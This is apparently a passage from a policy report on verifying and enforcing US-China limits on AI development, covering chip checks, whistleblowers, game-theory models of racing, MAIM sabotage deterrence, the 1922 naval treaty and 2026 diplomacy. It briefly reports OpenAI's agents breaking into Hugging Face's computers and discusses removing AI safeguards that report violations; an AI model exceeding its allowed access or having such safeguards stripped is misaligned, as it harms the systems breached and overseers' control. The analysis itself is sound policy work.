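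Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, 12.5 per cent of violations get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If they always fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same flawed chip, they catch only 50 per cent. Three similar devices may therefore catch fewer violations than one device combined with a good whistleblower programme.

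Interviews and whistleblowers can also make technical checks harder to defeat, because a state that wanted to alter its chips would need engineers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project could use fewer people and vet them closely, and AI may soon do much of their work. Interviews and whistleblowers are therefore likely to become less reliable as AI improves.

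Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly accuses an honest country 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation is 14 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose asking the accused country for an explanation first, then, if necessary, carrying out a focused investigation or temporarily pausing work at the suspected data centre. Governments have accepted some uncertainty before. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said of a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted in Harack and colleagues).

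### Finding out what researchers work on

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. Governments could interview leading researchers and track where they work, as Scher and colleagues suggest for the MIRI treaty. Barnett thinks others might then notice if several researchers disappeared into a secret programme. This approach would work poorly if researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, or if a government refused to discuss classified research. A government without a secret programme would also find it hard to prove that it didn't have one.

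A formal whistleblower programme could help. Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors, so they could recognise false ones. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and rewards could encourage them to speak. Embedded evaluators could hold these meetings inside companies, although a state laboratory might not admit them. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

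If AI systems do the research, inspectors will have fewer people to question. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. Somebody would then have to remove the safeguard before cheating, and that person could become a witness. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of work could probably make today's systems follow such rules, but that doing the same with far more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

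### What could start now

Governments would not have to wait for new hardware to begin. The three reports give rough estimates of when different methods could be ready:

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Less than a year |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Almost immediately, if governments allow access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation |
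| Secure location devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Secure location checks built into new chips | At least two years, and longer to replace old chips |
| Detailed rules on what data centres compute | Not verifiable today, but probably within five years of serious effort |

These periods start once serious work begins, and little had been done when the reports appeared. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. By comparison, Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

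Giving inspectors more access can make up for missing verification technology. Barnett suggests that in an emergency, countries could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would reveal almost nothing about what the chips had been used for, but their owners would lose the income and services the chips provided. Governments that wanted to keep using their chips would have to show inspectors more or wait for better verification devices.

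More time may not solve some other problems. Harack and colleagues expect agreements on the detailed behaviour of AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of effort, because armed forces will not want to reveal how the weapons work. They also know of no way to check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a sample, but could not prove that the chips left in use were identical. Even with full access to a model, evaluators cannot yet reliably tell whether it is dangerous.

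No one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors could then watch closely. That would reduce the need for proof of deletion, but only if the security was in place before training began and held throughout.

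## Whether rivals would keep to a limit

Inspectors can detect cheating, but governments also need a reason not to cheat. Whether the United States and China would keep to a limit depends on how much each could gain by breaking it and how the other would respond.

### When holding back pays

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, A gets 3 when both sides hold and 4 when it races alone, so cheating gains it 1. Suppose B catches A with probability d and then imposes a penalty. A does at least as well by holding if

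d × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must be 2 to offset a gain of 1, assuming A keeps its gain even when caught. If B could also take the gain away, a penalty of 1 would be enough.

No court can fine either country, so the most likely penalty is that B starts racing too. A then gets 1 per round instead of 3, a loss of 2. When d is 50 per cent, one round of B racing is just enough to deter A. If racing alone were worth 7, A would gain 4, and B would have to keep racing for four rounds to deter it, or longer if A cares less about later losses. But racing alone may give A a lead so large that B can no longer punish it.

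A shorter breakout time makes cheating more attractive because it gives B less time to notice. Suppose monitors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any month:

| Months the cheat needs | Chance of discovery in time | Penalty needed for a gain of 1 | Penalty needed for a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 47% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 14.8 |
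| 1 | 10% | 10 | 40 |

In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worth only 2, so A does not want to race if B holds, but it worries that B will race. If A thinks B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore holds if p is at least 50 per cent.

A larger prize raises that threshold. If racing alone is worth 2.5, A needs to be 67 per cent confident that B will hold, and at 3 it needs to be certain. Above 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A longer breakout time lowers the threshold, because A can respond before B gets far ahead. If that raises the value of holding alone from 0 to 0.5, A needs to be only 33 per cent confident at the original prize.

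Restraint is more fragile with more players if any one of them can end it by racing. If A judges each rival separately, then with two rivals it must be 71 per cent confident that each will hold back to be 50 per cent confident that both will. With five rivals, as each signatory of the White House Accord has, it must be 87 per cent confident in each to be 50 per cent confident in all of them. This is one reason to start with only the United States and China, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

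Promises help little, even in the trust dilemma. A is better off when B holds, whether A intends to hold (3 instead of 0) or race (2 instead of 1). A would therefore promise restraint in either case, so B learns little from the promise. B would learn much more from an action that would be foolish if A planned to race, such as giving up some of its chips.

### What models of AI races find

These conditions fit Fudenberg and Koh's results on risk and hidden progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a simpler model in which a close contest makes developers careless. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is its chance of avoiding disaster.

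Suppose developer A's skill is 0.8 and developer B's is 0.5, both know this, and neither gains anything if the other wins. If A's care exceeds 0.3, B can overtake it by being more reckless. A therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If A's lead were only 0.1, the chance would be 90 per cent. This result agrees with what Roussel and colleagues found for states.

Adding teams usually narrows the lead. If skill is random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a seventh with six. The average chance of avoiding disaster falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent.

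Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill. The teams in their model have no agreement to check, so they can learn only who is ahead, and a narrow gap leads both to cut corners. Inspections can provide a different kind of information, so this finding does not necessarily count against them. Inspectors would do better to report whether each side is below the limit without revealing how far each has got. FlexHEG devices could do this.

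In these models, each country is a single player with settled aims. The Commerce Department's decisions to allow H200 sales in January and restrict rented chips in November suggest that the United States does not behave like one.

### Enforcement by sabotage

If a treaty cannot punish a state for breaking a limit, a rival might do so by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks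 and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want those powers to make it more stable.

The idea assumes that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival because the rival would either use it to dominate or lose control of it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, still fears a loss of control. In a November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly more capable system.

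The state must also be able to detect the project and stop it in time. That is plausible while frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on exposed power and cooling equipment. It becomes less plausible if developers can spread training across many sites or make progress mainly through better methods. If the project's researchers and backup copies survive, sabotage only delays it.

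In the prisoner's dilemma, sabotage lowers the expected value of racing alone. If racing alone has a payoff of 4, joint restraint has a payoff of 3, and a successful attack reduces the racer's payoff to 1, then racing alone is worth less than joint restraint when the attack has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If the payoff from racing alone is 7 instead of 4, the chance has to exceed two in three.

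The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose B rates the harm of losing the race at 10 and the harm of a war at 100. Sabotage that works half the time prevents 5 units of harm on average, so B should attempt it only if the risk of war is below 5 per cent. If B thinks losing would be as bad as war, it should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. B's threat is therefore most believable when B is willing to accept a high risk of war.

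MAIM also lacks the clear threshold for action that helps nuclear deterrence work. A government that threatens to retaliate for a nuclear strike can wait until the strike has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act before superintelligence exists, using uncertain evidence about a model whose abilities even its developer may not understand. It could start a war by attacking a harmless project.

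Defenders can reply that sabotage can begin with methods short of bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments could also agree in advance on what would justify an attack, as MIRI's draft treaty does. If a state would attack anyway to avoid permanent defeat, it is safer for its rival to know that beforehand. Secret sabotage carries less risk of war than bombing, but it deters less, because a company whose training run fails may blame a software fault.

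Both sides can cite Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The attack did not start a war, but Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Iraq also had far less ability to strike back than China or the United States would have.

### How the Washington Naval Treaty held and failed

The Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, was a cap without inspectors or an agreed punishment. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and of aircraft carriers:

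| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the powers stopped building them for ten years.

When the Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, about half of them unfinished. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its cables and learned that it would settle for 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, their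 larger fleets would have struggled to fight near Japan, which made the lower limit less dangerous for Tokyo.

The conditions for restraint were good. A battleship took several years to build, in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, so a country that cheated would gain little before its rivals noticed. The penalty for cheating was also severe, because the United States could build far more ships than Japan if the race resumed.

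Navies competed instead in ships that the treaty did not cap. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. By the end of the 1920s Japan had built or begun 12 heavy cruisers of roughly this type, and the British Empire 15. A conference in Geneva failed to limit them in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited them for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy stayed out of that part. The Washington limits also encouraged the United States and Japan to turn unfinished battlecruisers and battleships into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the Second World War. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers to run their models for longer.

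Japan's navy had resented its lower ratio from the start, and by 1934 the Japanese government wanted equality. Britain and the United States refused. The treaty let any member leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. In January 1936, Japan walked out of talks on a replacement treaty.

The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but no longer their total tonnage. Its escalator clause allowed members to exceed the limits if an outsider did. Such a clause makes holding back less risky, as a longer breakout time does, because the honest side can respond after a rival cheats. In 1938, when Japan refused to disclose its plans, the three powers used the clause to raise the limit for battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000, but they didn't know how large their response needed to be. Japan had already begun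 the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

Still, the battleship limits held for more than a decade. AI rivals would probably find a limit harder to keep, because a large training run takes weeks or months and even a short lead may be valuable.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. The two governments began a new dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".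 CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The channel could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into the other's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, which would also make the situation MAIM describes less dangerous.

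But the governments have published few details. They have not explained which incidents count or what notice each side owes (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, wants each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

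*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes something firmer. It calls for a shared scale of risks and rules on what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The last rule would introduce a penalty, but only for concealing an incident. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

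Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither government announced a major breakthrough.

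The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", a notable change from his rejection of "globalist regulation" the day before. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent gave one specific result, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA found no mention of the new result in the written statements from Shenzhen. The governments would still have to decide which operations the new understanding covers and how much a human must do,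 and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Officials scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December.

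Neither side has publicly offered to limit its training compute, delay a model or admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. Neither has publicly proposed a penalty for racing ahead. Washington has not publicly offered to relax its chip controls in exchange for a shared limit. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

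What the two governments have agreed may improve their expectations of each other, which matters if they are in a trust dilemma, but it does not reduce the gain from cheating if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither has yet offered to give up as much as Hughes did in 1921. Such an offer would be better evidence of a government's intentions than another promise. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over chips or minerals could interrupt it as early as January, when the trade truce expires.
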